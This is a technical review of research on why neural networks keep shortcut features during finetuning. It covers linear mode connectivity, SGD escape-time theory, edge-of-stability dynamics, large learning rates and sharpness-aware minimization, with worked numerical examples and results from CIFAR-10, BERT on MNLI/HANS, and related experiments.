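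Large networks have many low-loss paths around loss barriers. Lubana and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that a continuous path of low loss connects any two minima, even if one network relies on an object's background and the other on its shape. The theorem requires certain smooth activation functions and at least one spare neuron in each layer. A barrier between a shortcut and an intended solution therefore lies on one particular path, and there is no particular reason to expect gradient descent to follow it.

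Conversely, two networks can be linearly connected and still use different features. Consider a classifier with one weight on the cue and one on the intended feature. On data where the two features agree, the weights (5, 1) and (1, 5) both give a margin of 6, and so does every point between them. No loss barrier separates the two classifiers, but they disagree whenever the cue and the intended feature conflict.

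### Finetuning on images without the cue

Lubana and colleagues tested claim 3 by adding an artificial cue to CIFAR-10 photographs, a box of 3 by 3 pixels whose position indicated the class. They varied the share of training images with a box between experiments. They trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 classifiers on these images, then finetuned them for 100 epochs on photographs without boxes.

At small and medium learning rates, the finetuned network stayed linearly connected to the original on images with boxes, and it still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two networks and the finetuned one ignored the box. This happened even at small learning rates when every image in the first round of training had a box.

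That last result fits poorly with the idea that a region of the loss surface protects a shortcut, because the networks that relied most completely on the box were the easiest to finetune away from it. Lubana and colleagues explain that these networks had learned nothing from the objects themselves, so they had to change how they classified images to fit the new data. A network that had seen some ordinary photographs could already classify them fairly well, so finetuning had less error to correct.

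The other networks kept the shortcut, but the rival explanation also predicts this. The box never pointed to the wrong class in either round of training, and training on data without a cue does not directly discourage a network from using it. Linear connectivity may be just another sign that the network changed little. A network whose weights barely change will usually be linearly connected to its earlier self and use the same cue, whatever kept the weights from changing.

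### From connectivity to mechanism

Lubana and colleagues call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their loss unaffected. For example, a network that relies on the box is dissimilar to one that ignores it, because moving the box affects only the first network's loss. Their main conjecture is that if two minima can't be linearly connected, even after reordering neurons, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar.

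Their warning about finetuning needs the reverse: that a finetuned network which is still linearly connected to the original must still use the same cue. The classifiers with weights (5, 1) and (1, 5) show that this isn't true in general, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions. They expect it to hold when the cue and the intended feature differ in complexity, and offer a proof for a network with one hidden layer:

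$$f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \max(0,\, w_j^\top x)$$

The theorem is that two such networks cannot be linearly connected if they fit the data perfectly using cues of different complexity. A cue's complexity is roughly the number of separate pieces a decision rule needs to divide the cue's values into the two classes.

The main step is showing that linearly connected networks must activate the same neurons on each training example. If the loss stays at zero along the line between two networks, the output on each example stays constant. A neuron that switched on or off partway along the line would put an upward kink in the output. Every neuron has the same positive output weight, so no other neuron could cancel that kink, and therefore no neuron can switch. The rest of the argument is that cues of different complexity require different patterns of active neurons.

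The positive output weights are also a problem because they make the output a convex function of the input, and a convex function cannot take the values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 at five evenly spaced points. The harder cue in Lubana and colleagues' example has this alternating pattern, so the network in the theorem could not fit the data from that cue alone. Allowing negative output weights would fix this, but then the kinks could cancel and the proof would no longer work. The theorem therefore only weakly supports the claim about finetuning, even in small networks.

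The experiments are better support. Lubana and colleagues trained separate networks on CIFAR-10 with and without boxes and tried to connect them. No straight line worked, even after they reordered the neurons. But they easily found a curved path of the form

$$w(t) = (1-t)^2 w_A + 2t(1-t)\,w_M + t^2 w_B$$

by training the middle point $w_M$ to keep the loss low along the curve. A curve that worked for one version of the images did not generally work for the others, such as those where the box was in a random position.

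### Removing the box with 2,500 clean images

In a harder and more realistic test, Lubana and colleagues set aside 2,500 CIFAR-10 training images without boxes as the only clean data for finetuning. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy when 80 percent of the images in the first round of training had a box. The last column shows how often the network predicts the class indicated by the box when the photograph shows a different class. A network that ignores the box should score about 10 percent there.

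| Method | No box | Correct box | Random box | Follows box over photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning, medium learning rate | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Finetuning, small learning rate | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| Last layer first, then whole network | 64.4 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 48.0 |
| Connectivity-based finetuning | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |

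Ordinary finetuning did well on clean images but badly when the box was in a random position, so testing only on clean images would have missed the shortcut. The medium learning rate weakened the shortcut more than the small one did, and it worked better when boxes had been more common in the first round of training. Accuracy with randomly placed boxes was 23.6 percent when 60 percent of the first-round images had a box, and 49.6 percent when 90 percent did. This agrees with the result for networks first trained only on images with boxes, but the pattern did not appear in the two other datasets that Lubana and colleagues tried.

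The 27.0 percent for last-layer retraining is hard to attribute to a barrier, because there are none when only the last layer changes. The new layer also started from random weights, so it didn't begin at the shortcut. The network still relied on the box, probably because its features responded similarly to a box and to the objects the box stood for. Kirichenko and colleagues had much more success with last-layer retraining, but their retraining data contained many counterexamples. The two studies used different images and cues, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the content of the data matters more than the shape of the loss surface.

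### Building a barrier on purpose

The last row of the table is for a method that Lubana and colleagues designed to move a network away from the region where it started. Let $w_s$ be the original shortcut weights, $w$ the weights in training, and $w_t$ a random point on the straight line between them. Connectivity-based finetuning minimizes

$$L(w; D_{\text{clean}}) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_t\,\big|\,1 - L(w_t; D_{\text{cue}})\,\big| \;+\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big\lVert \bar r_k^{\,\text{cue}} - \bar r_k^{\,\text{clean}} \big\rVert^2$$

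The three terms have different jobs:

- The clean-data loss teaches the network to classify images without the cue.
- The barrier loss pushes the loss on images with the cue towards 1 along the line back to $w_s$, so that the network ends up somewhere that isn't linearly connected to the shortcut.
- The invariance loss compares the average last-layer features $\bar r_k$ of each of the $K$ classes with and without the cue, and pulls the two averages together.

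The method clearly works on CIFAR-10, and Lubana and colleagues take this as further support for their conjecture. But it has an advantage over the other methods in the table because it also uses labelled images with the cue. Its invariance loss directly penalizes the network for responding to the box.

The barrier loss can discourage use of the cue even when no barrier is possible, as in the two-weight classifier, whose loss is convex. Suppose the classifier starts with weights of 5 on the cue and 1 on the intended feature, which gives a margin of 6 when the features agree. For the loss halfway between the old and new weights to be 1, the margin there must be about −0.54, so the margin at the new weights must be about −7.1. If the new weight on the intended feature is 4, the barrier loss has to push the weight on the cue to about −11, which makes the classifier predict the opposite of the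 cue.

In experiments on the Dominoes dataset, a picture of clothing next to each photograph served as the cue. Without the invariance loss, the finetuned network scored 71.3 percent when the clothing was absent and 20.1 percent when it was present and indicated the correct class, so the network had learned to avoid the class that the clothing indicated.

The barrier loss did more than the invariance loss to break the network's reliance on the box. On CIFAR-10, removing the barrier loss lowered accuracy with random boxes only from 69.5 to 66.3 percent, but the network followed the box rather than the photograph more often, with the rate rising from 9.7 to 23.5 percent. Removing the invariance loss left that rate at 9.7 percent and lowered accuracy with random boxes to 68.1 percent. On CIFAR-100, where the box's colour and position together identified the class, accuracy with random boxes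 was 23.0 percent with both losses, 11.3 percent without the barrier loss, and 23.5 percent without the invariance loss. However, the barrier loss can discourage use of the cue even where no barrier exists, so its success is not good evidence that a barrier is what stops ordinary finetuning from removing a shortcut.

### One hundred copies of BERT

Separate finetuning runs of a language model can end up with different shortcuts even when no one has planted a cue. McCoy and colleagues finetuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, all starting from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the classifier on top of BERT.

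On ordinary MNLI pairs, the copies were almost equally accurate, and two copies gave the same label 93.1 percent of the time on average. On the HANS pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule, average accuracy was 28 percent, and it varied enormously between copies:

| Type of sentence pair | Lowest accuracy | Average | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
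| With a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| With a relative clause | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| With a conjunction | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Finetuning is path-dependent if details that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the examples, affect what the network learns. Finetuning BERT on MNLI is strongly path-dependent, although MNLI accuracy alone would not reveal it. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface probably has many local minima that training could reach equally easily, so small incidental differences determine which one it reaches, but they did not examine the loss surface to check.

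### Clusters of finetuned networks

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, did examine it, using the same 100 copies. For each pair of networks, they measured the loss on a sample of 512 examples at intervals of one tenth along the straight line between their weights.

Barrier height can miss a bump on a path that is lower than its ends. If the losses along a line are 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.5, the barrier height is zero, yet there is a clear rise between two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore use the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height on any segment of the line:

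$$\mathrm{CG}(w_A, w_B) = \max_{\beta,\gamma}\; B\big(w(\beta),\, w(\gamma)\big), \qquad 0 \le \beta, \gamma \le 1$$

In this example, it is 0.15. They then grouped the networks so that gaps were small within a group and large between groups.

The MNLI networks formed two clusters. The 12 networks in the smaller cluster averaged 9.6 percent on the HANS pairs that contradict the overlap rule, compared with 30.1 percent in the larger one. The two clusters' average MNLI scores were much closer, at 83.9 and 84.4 percent. Juneja and colleagues also tried reordering the neurons, but their matching algorithm left every neuron in place, so differences in neuron order probably don't explain the barriers.

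However, neither of the clusters separated by these barriers has learned the intended solution. Even the better cluster does badly on those HANS pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. Models in the larger cluster use some syntax, but tend to rely on another shortcut, accepting a hypothesis if it is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. For example, this shortcut leads to the wrong conclusion that the artist slept when the premise is "If the artist slept, the actor ran".

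The other two tasks give weaker evidence. In one, networks identified duplicate questions from Quora, and a second test set contained questions in which rearranging the words could change the meaning. The clusters again differed on this second set, but only slightly, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.436 and 0.424. The difference on ordinary questions was greater relative to the variation within the larger cluster, so these clusters may partly reflect general quality. In the other task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 networks was separate from the rest. It did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources, but a single network's result could easily be due to chance.

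Juneja and colleagues also measured how sharp each MNLI minimum was and found that sharpness predicted performance on HANS much less well than cluster membership did. This agrees with the near-zero correlation that *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* found in 50 of the same networks. If the region where a network ends up matters but the flatness of that region doesn't, claim 3 could be true while claim 4, that flatter shortcuts are harder to remove, is false.

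Even the role of barriers is uncertain, because grouping networks by the distance between their weights also produced clear clusters that predicted HANS accuracy. Juneja and colleagues point out that distance and convexity gap are related differently within clusters and between them, so distance is probably not the full explanation. But networks that learn different rules might move in different directions, ending up both further apart and with a barrier between them.

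### Can a run change cluster?

Juneja and colleagues compared the Quora networks at three stages of finetuning to check whether networks that start in the poorer cluster move to the better one with enough training. Some networks near the edge of the poorer cluster drifted towards the better one. Those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre, so a network's early position gives some indication of which rule it will finally use. Juneja and colleagues conclude that these basins can trap a training run.

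Calling the poorer cluster a "trap" may be too strong. The learning rate fell steadily towards zero during finetuning, so networks could not move far late in training anyway. The training data also stayed the same, so no new counterexamples could push a network out of the cluster. Juneja and colleagues easily found curved paths of nearly constant loss between the MNLI clusters. Networks along these paths did worse on HANS, but the paths did provide a way out of the poorer cluster.

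A better test would finetune copies from the centre and the edge of the smaller MNLI cluster on the same HANS-style counterexamples. If the basin helps the shortcut persist, the central copies should take longer to lose it, even after controlling for how strongly each copy initially followed the overlap rule.

### Does longer pretraining make runs more alike?

Path dependence seems to vary with the starting point. Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer than BERT and with a slightly different objective. The RoBERTa networks did much better on the HANS overlap pairs and showed no clear clusters. BERT's clusters also largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the new classifier on its own before finetuning the whole network, which made the runs' starting points more similar.

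Longer pretraining may make finetuning less path-dependent. After enough pretraining, one set of features may be clearly the most useful for a task, so that every finetuning run relies on it. The runs would then end up in the same region of the loss landscape and generalize in the same way.

The evidence for this is thin. RoBERTa's pretraining differs from BERT's in more than length, and the barriers between RoBERTa networks were about as high as those between BERT networks, even though the RoBERTa networks did not form clusters. It is also unclear how the inference applies to today's large language models, which train on far more text than BERT did but usually go through most of it only a few times. Juneja and colleagues tested only models with about a hundred million weights.

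Less path dependence would not necessarily mean fewer shortcuts. If one cue stands out after pretraining, every finetuning run might learn the same shortcut. Researchers would then gain little from finetuning several copies and keeping the one that generalizes best. That strategy is reasonable for BERT because its HANS scores vary widely between runs.

### Different functions in one convex region

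Finetuning runs share a long stretch of training, the pretraining, and even a short shared stretch can have a large effect. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, trained a network for a while, made several copies, and continued training each copy with its data in a different order. When the copies were made after an early phase of training, mixtures of their final weights had lower training loss than the final networks themselves, throughout the region between the copies and not just on the lines joining pairs of them. The copies ended about as far from each other as from the point where they split, so the result isn't just an effect of examining a tiny part of the loss surface.

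This is good evidence that networks with a common history tend to end up in one connected region, as claim 3 requires. But the copies computed different functions. When they did not fit the training data perfectly, the set of examples that every copy got right was much smaller than a single copy's accuracy would suggest. Yunis concludes that whether two networks' weights can be mixed is only loosely related to how similarly the networks behave.

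Some of that disagreement is expected. If ten networks are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all ten will be right on only about 35 percent of examples. The experiment also didn't check which cues the copies used, so the copies could make different mistakes while relying on the same shortcut. Still, a finetuned network that is linearly connected to the original may not have kept all of the original's behaviour.

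Yunis also proposes an explanation for the connectivity that doesn't depend on flatness. A weight matrix can be split into components, each with a direction (its singular vectors) and a strength (its singular value). The strongest components tend to grow fastest and settle early in training. Copies that separate after this point share their strongest components, and the more they share, the more easily their weights can be mixed. Copies without a common history didn't share these components, and no low-loss line connected them, even when the rest of their training was the same. This is a correlation, but it suggests that finetuning might stay in one region because it rarely changes the strongest components.

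If so, forcing a network to use other components might make it learn other features. Yunis tried this on images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, where the digit was the easier cue. The method trains in rounds and uses the singular vectors to restrict how the weights can change. The networks relied on the digit in early rounds and heavily on the photograph in later ones. A version that did not use the matrix structure of the weights learned no new features, so the choice of directions mattered. The approach has not yet carried over to language models, where several other ways of making a group of models learn different features worked no better on unfamiliar text than training the models independently.

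## Leaving a basin through noise, large steps and sharpness-aware training

The best theoretical support for claim 4, that flatter shortcuts are harder to remove, comes from research on how gradient descent leaves a basin. Random noise can move the weights out of the basin, or the steps can be so large for the local curvature that each one overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Flatness makes both less likely. However, both analyses assume that the training data stays the same, and finetuning changes it.

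### How noise carries the weights out

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient over the whole dataset is zero, but the random batches that SGD uses keep moving the weights. *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) calculates how long this movement takes to carry the weights out of a basin.

We can simplify their argument by considering only one direction. Let $h$ be the curvature in that direction, $B$ the batch size, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\Delta L$ the height of the loss barrier.

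1. The noise in the gradient has a variance of about $h/B$. Averaging over a batch divides the variance by $B$, and near a minimum the variance for single examples is about equal to the curvature.
2. Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h$ and adds noise with variance $\eta^2 h/B$. The two effects balance when the weights have a variance of about $\eta/2B$ around the minimum. The curvature cancels out because a steeper basin has both stronger noise and a stronger pull back.
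3. In a quadratic basin, the edge is at distance $r = \sqrt{2\Delta L/h}$, which is further away if the basin is flatter.
4. The weights follow a bell curve, so the chance of finding them at the edge is proportional to $e^{-Br^2/\eta}$. The average wait grows as the inverse of that chance.

Substituting for $r$ gives

$$\log(\text{escape time}) \approx \frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta\, h}$$

The full theorem also accounts for the curvature at the top of the barrier. The average number of steps is

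$$T = \frac{2\pi}{\eta\,|h_b|}\, e^{E}, \qquad E = s\,\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta\, h_a} + (1-s)\,\frac{2B\,\Delta L}{\eta\,|h_b|}$$

where $h_a$ is the curvature at the minimum, $h_b$ is the curvature at the top of the barrier, both in the direction of escape, and $s$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path.

Suppose that the barrier is 0.01 high, the batch size is 32, and the curvature has the same magnitude at the top as at the bottom:

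| Curvature | Learning rate | Exponent | Steps to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 6.4 | 38,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 64 | $4 \times 10^{30}$ |
| 1 | 0.1 | 6.4 | 38,000 |

Making the basin ten times flatter multiplies the exponent by ten, and making the learning rate ten times larger cancels this exactly. If the basin is flatter only at the bottom, the exponent rises less. With $s = 1/2$, it rises from 6.4 to 35.2, which is still far too high for escape in practice.

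The comparison holds the barrier height fixed, so the flatter basin is also wider. In the simplified formula, the exponent is $Br^2/\eta$, which depends on the basin's width and not separately on its curvature. If two basins were equally wide but one were a hundred times sharper, the sharper one would have a barrier a hundred times higher, and both would be equally hard to leave. Low curvature at a shortcut therefore predicts persistence only if the basin is also wide.

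Xie and colleagues tested the formula on small networks with ten neurons per hidden layer. They trained each network, then counted the steps until some weight had moved more than 0.05 from its starting value, repeating this 100 times for each setting. The logarithm of the escape rate varied with sharpness, batch size and learning rate as predicted. But they varied sharpness by rescaling the weights, and rescaled the 0.05 limit to match, so the flatter regions were always wider too. The limit was arbitrary, and they didn't check for a loss barrier there. They also used this approach with logistic regression, whose loss is convex and has no separate basins. The experiments are good evidence about how fast noise moves the weights a given distance, but weaker evidence about crossing barriers.

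### Where the escape theory fits finetuning poorly

The theory is meant for slow escapes, in which the weights settle into a basin long before they leave it. Finetuning runs are often too short for such escapes. Three passes through MNLI in batches of 32 take about 36,800 steps, which is about as long as the weights would stay in even the sharper basin in the table. In a short run, noise alone would rarely remove a shortcut, whichever basin the weights were in, and the difference in flatness would hardly matter.

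Most finetuning of language models uses Adam or a variant of it instead of plain SGD, which changes how the noise relates to the curvature. Xie and colleagues cite their later work showing that SGD favours flat minima much more strongly than Adam does.

A more basic problem is that counterexamples in the new data can remove the minimum at the old weights, leaving no barrier to cross. When trained without noise on counterexamples alone, at a learning rate of 0.01, the two-weight classifier that relied on a cue corrects its errors after about 250 steps. The theory fits better when the new data lack the cue and are similar to the old data, but then the shortcut can survive simply because nothing in the data contradicts it.

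Lubana et al. and Juneja et al. found curved paths of low loss that go around the barrier between networks that use different rules. The theory helps explain why SGD might never take these paths. Where the loss surface is completely flat, the formula for the noise gives zero, so Xie et al. expect almost no movement along them.

### Steps too large for the curvature

A basin can also be unstable without any noise. For a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, each step of gradient descent changes the distance $x$ from the minimum as follows:

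$$x \leftarrow (1 - \eta h)\,x$$

If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, the factor is below −1, so the weights jump back and forth across the minimum and end up further away each time. This means that gradient descent can settle in a minimum only if it is flat enough for the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is a curvature of 20. The distance to the minimum halves at every step if the curvature is 15, but grows by half if it is 25, which makes it 58 times larger after ten steps.

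Real networks often train close to this limit. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that when each step uses the whole dataset, the largest Hessian eigenvalue tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and stay there. In one example, training took 3,700 steps with a learning rate small enough to avoid the limit and 1,000 steps with a larger one. Training on a quadratic loss would diverge above the limit, but *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability* (2025) explains that real loss surfaces have a self-stabilizing effect that keeps the sharpness near the limit.

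Small batches make the condition stricter. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives a limit of $2/\eta$ on the Hessian's trace instead of just its largest eigenvalue. A minimum with a thousand eigenvalues of 0.1 would be stable for full-batch training at a learning rate of 0.1, but its trace of 100 is well above the SGD limit of 20. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers switched from full-batch training to SGD just before the network converged. The weights left the minimum they had been approaching and settled at another with slightly lower test error.

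The limit also applies to adaptive optimizers. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) describes earlier work showing that Adam typically runs at the edge of stability when the calculation includes its step size for each weight.

A network can leave a sharp minimum and still compute the same function. One example is a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, that predicts $abx$ and must output 1 when $x$ is 1. *Product-Stability* (2026) analyses losses of this form and notes that gradient descent moves away from a minimum that is slightly too sharp for the learning rate, however close to it training starts. At a learning rate of 0.025, the sharpness limit is 80, and the minimum at $a = 10$, $b = 0.1$ has a sharpness of 100. If training starts at $a = 10$, $b = 0.1001$, the loss rises above 100 before the weights settle at about $a = 7.2$, $b = 0.14$, where the sharpness is about 51. The product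 $ab$ is still 1, so the network computes the same function at this flatter minimum. A shortcut could also survive such a move.

Ordinary finetuning rarely makes a basin unstable. A smaller learning rate raises the limit on sharpness, so a basin that was stable in earlier training remains stable if the loss surface stays the same. Earlier training at a learning rate of 0.1 tends to leave a sharpness of around 20, and finetuning at 0.01 would push the weights out of the basin only if the sharpness exceeded 200. This fits Lubana and colleagues' finding that finetuning on data without the cue usually removed a shortcut only at a large learning rate. But a large rate also moves the weights further along every slope of the loss on the new data, so the finding doesn't show that instability removed the shortcut.

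### Large learning rates and spurious correlations

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, ran the most extensive test of whether larger steps reduce reliance on shortcuts. They trained image classifiers and other networks at many learning rates, usually until the networks classified every training example correctly. The training data contained some counterexamples to the shortcut, which no longer predicted the label in the test data.

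The table shows the lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates they tried. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate.

| Dataset | Cue | Counterexamples in training | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour of the digit | 2.5% | ResNet-18 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Colored MNIST | Colour of the digit | 2.5% | ResNet-50 | 55.7 | 86.4 |
| Double MNIST | A second, brighter digit | 2.5% | ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
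| MNIST-CIFAR | A digit next to the photograph | 10% | ResNet-18 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| Parity | Whether a short string has an odd number of 1s | 10% | Fully connected | 55.3 | 85.7 |
| Moons and stars | Location of the shape | 10% | Fully connected | 74.3 | 81.2 |

These differences are large for a single training setting, and they tended to be bigger in networks with more capacity. On Colored MNIST, a fully connected network gained only about 3 points, from 72.7 to 76.1 percent. Barsbey and colleagues also finetuned a pretrained vision transformer on photographs of faces. Its accuracy on the worst group ranged from 40.9 to 48.2 percent, so the benefit was also smaller in the experiment closest to ordinary finetuning. The patterns were similar with Adam.

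The sweeps stopped before training diverged or test accuracy fell drastically, so even the "large" learning rates here were workable. The highest accuracies are the best results on test data in which the researchers had already broken the correlation. Someone who doesn't know about the shortcut wouldn't have such data to help choose a learning rate.

### Why larger steps might help

Barsbey and colleagues propose an explanation based on counterexamples to the easy cue. Early in training, a network learns the cue and gets the counterexamples wrong. A large learning rate makes its weights and output scores grow quickly, so it becomes confident in its wrong answers. The loss on a confidently wrong example grows in proportion to the scores, while the loss on a correct one shrinks exponentially, so the counterexamples come to dominate the gradient.

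Suppose 2.5 percent of the examples are counterexamples and the network follows the cue with the same margin on every example. The counterexamples contribute about 10 percent of the total loss at a margin of 1 and about 95 percent at a margin of 5. The gradient on the cue weight opposes the cue once the margin exceeds about 3.7.

But this calculation doesn't involve the learning rate, and a network trained with small steps could eventually reach the same margin. Barsbey and colleagues suggest that small steps let a network keep the shortcut and memorize the counterexamples separately, while large steps seem to disrupt the parts of the network that rely on the cue. In one small network, they observed a neuron that relied increasingly on the cue until a single large gradient update sharply reduced that reliance. Across datasets and models, test accuracy also correlated strongly with the peak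 share of the loss that came from counterexamples during training. They acknowledge that this is far from a complete explanation.

With ResNet-18, varying the batch size gave nearly the same best accuracy as varying the learning rate (90.3 against 92.2 percent on Colored MNIST, and 46.2 against 47.5 percent on MNIST-CIFAR). This is roughly what we would expect if noise helped networks leave shortcut basins, because the escape-time formula depends on the ratio of batch size to learning rate. However, the experiment doesn't separate that effect from the effect of confident errors.

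The cue itself may also make the loss surface sharper. Barsbey and colleagues describe earlier research in which the surface grew steeper in directions representing unreliable features, until the network relied on them less. This did not happen with infinitely small steps, so step size seems to matter. If, as this suggests, a shortcut is sharp in the direction that controls the cue, large steps would destabilize it more than the intended solution, the opposite of what claim 2 predicts.

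These experiments included counterexamples from the first step, so the results are mainly about preventing shortcuts. The proposed mechanism would not operate with cue-free finetuning data, because there would be no confident errors on counterexamples to correct.

### Sharpness-aware training and harder features

If shortcuts lie in the flattest regions of the loss landscape, a method that seeks flat regions should make networks rely more on shortcuts. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is such a method, so it can be used to test this prediction.

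Barsbey and colleagues tested a version of SAM that scales each weight's perturbation to the size of the weight. As they varied the perturbation distance, ResNet-18's accuracy ranged from 68.7 to 91.0 percent on Colored MNIST and from 85.7 to 95.8 percent on Double MNIST, so seeking flatness could greatly reduce reliance on the shortcut cue. On MNIST-CIFAR, the method's best accuracy was only 34.1 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for a larger learning rate.

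The linear classifiers that Springer and colleagues fitted to networks' last layers measured how much information a network contains about each feature, regardless of which feature it uses for its own predictions. SAM lowered the classifiers' error on the harder feature, and often on the easier one too. On photographs of faces, the error for hair colour fell from 10.9 to 8.7 percent, and on Waterbirds, the error for the type of bird fell from 11.7 to 7.8 percent.

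The harder feature was the person's gender in the first dataset and the background in the second. Other studies treat both as shortcuts. SAM therefore improved the network's representation of those cues, and the results don't show that the network relied on them less. In the other two datasets, the shortcut was easy and the intended feature was hard, as is usually assumed. When a handwritten digit appeared alongside a photograph, the error for the photograph fell from 12.7 to 10.2 percent. When the digit appeared alongside a picture of clothing, the error for the clothing fell only from 11.6 to 10.5 percent, which is within the variation between runs.

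Better features could still help later finetuning. Springer and colleagues trained networks on several styles of image, then fitted a new last layer to a style the networks had not seen. SAM generally did better than SGD, usually by less than three percentage points.

### Does SAM's benefit depend on flatness?

Springer and colleagues attribute these improvements to changes in the gradient and think flatness isn't needed to explain them. The uphill step in each SAM update temporarily weakens the features that contribute most to correct predictions.

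Suppose the easy feature has a strength of 3 and the hard one a strength of 1, each with an output weight of 1. The margin is 4 and the error signal is 0.018. An uphill step of length 0.5 temporarily lowers the easy feature's output weight to 0.53 and the hard feature's to 0.84. Two things follow:

- The margin falls to 2.4 and the error signal rises to 0.082, so an example that the network already classifies well has about 4.5 times as much influence on the update.
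- The gradient that reaches each feature through its output weight is now 1.6 times as large for the hard feature as for the easy one. Before the uphill step, the two were equal.

To test this, Springer and colleagues built a small task in which one feature was a straight line and the other was a spiral. SGD classified the examples perfectly but learned the spiral poorly. A simplified SAM, which moved only the last layer uphill, learned both. They then changed SGD's gradient to imitate each of the two effects. Either change alone helped the network learn the spiral, and the two together matched the benefit of the simplified SAM. On this task, the benefit therefore doesn't require a search for flat regions. In real networks, they confirmed that SAM spreads influence more evenly across examples, but they couldn't measure the second effect.

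Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) gives more influence to examples that the network already gets right, whereas large learning rates are proposed to work by giving more influence to counterexamples to the shortcut. Both can strengthen the intended feature, but SAM could do so even when the data contain no counterexamples, because it partly undoes gradient starvation.

These results count against the simple reading of claim 2, that seeking flatness leads to shortcuts. They don't refute the claim itself, because SAM's effect on the gradient could outweigh any pull towards a flatter shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the wide minima found at large learning rates are associated with greater use of the intended features. To settle the question, researchers would need to measure the flatness of shortcut and intended solutions in the same networks at equal training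 loss.

### The cost of larger steps

A larger learning rate makes it easier to leave any basin, including one that contains useful features from pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that the amount of feature drift in language models during finetuning depends on the finetuning learning rate and the sharpness of the pretrained model. Sharpness tends to increase as the pretraining learning rate falls, so the same finetuning learning rate may damage a late pretraining checkpoint more than an earlier one.

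This is a serious drawback for removing shortcuts, because the intended solution often relies on features the network already has. BERT seems to have learned the grammar it needs for the HANS sentences during pretraining. Finetuning with very large steps might disrupt the word-overlap rule but also damage that grammatical knowledge, and a small finetuning dataset may have too few examples to relearn it. With enough counterexamples, a moderate learning rate can weaken the shortcut while leaving more of those features intact.

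## Whether a flatter language model is harder to change

A language model can resist finetuning by learning the new task slowly, or by learning it but keeping its old behaviour. A shortcut is old behaviour, so claim 4 (that flatter shortcuts are harder to remove) is mainly about the second kind of resistance. Studies of general finetuning measure both kinds, although they look at abilities that people want a model to keep. They mostly find that flatter models lose less of what they could already do and learn new tasks at least as well.

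### Equal pretraining loss, unequal flatness

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared models that had almost the same pretraining loss but different flatness. The models learned to fill in missing words, as BERT does in pretraining. Liu and colleagues made them differ in three ways:

- They continued training after the pretraining loss had stopped falling.
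- They changed the training method, for example by removing weight decay and dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), or by adding an adversarial objective meant to spoil later learning.
- They changed the size of the model.

Some of the training text came from an artificial grammar, so the researchers could calculate the lowest possible loss and check that the models had nearly reached it. They measured flatness by the Hessian trace of the pretraining loss, then tested how well each model could learn a new task. For the models trained on books, the new task was natural language inference on a small dataset. The table shows the effect of changing the training method.

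| Pretraining text | Training method | Pretraining loss | Hessian trace | Accuracy on new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | Ordinary | 3.204 | 8.0 | 55.7 |
| Artificial grammar | Adversarial | 3.206 | 19.3 | 50.2 |
| Books | Ordinary | 1.85 | 24.6 | 62.9 |
| Books | No dropout or weight decay | 1.85 | 34.9 | 60.2 |
| Books | No dropout or weight decay, with SAM | 1.89 | 22.2 | 62.5 |

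Increasing the model's size had a similar effect. On another task with the artificial grammar, a model with 950 million weights had a lower trace than one with 9 million (12.6 versus 19.8) and higher accuracy (50.5 versus 40.4 percent), with hardly any difference in pretraining loss. Larger models may also be better for reasons other than flatness, so the comparisons at a fixed size are more informative. Many of the tests trained only a linear classifier on the model's existing features, so they show that flatter models had more useful features, but not how easily finetuning could change them.

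Liu and colleagues also explain why longer training can flatten a model. The context often doesn't determine the missing word, so the gradient stays noisy even at the lowest possible loss. They prove that this noise makes SGD drift along the set of minima towards a smaller trace, much as artificial label noise does in the work of Gatmiry and colleagues. The drift is slow, taking a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta^2$ for a learning rate of $\eta$, and the proof holds only in the limit of very small learning rates.

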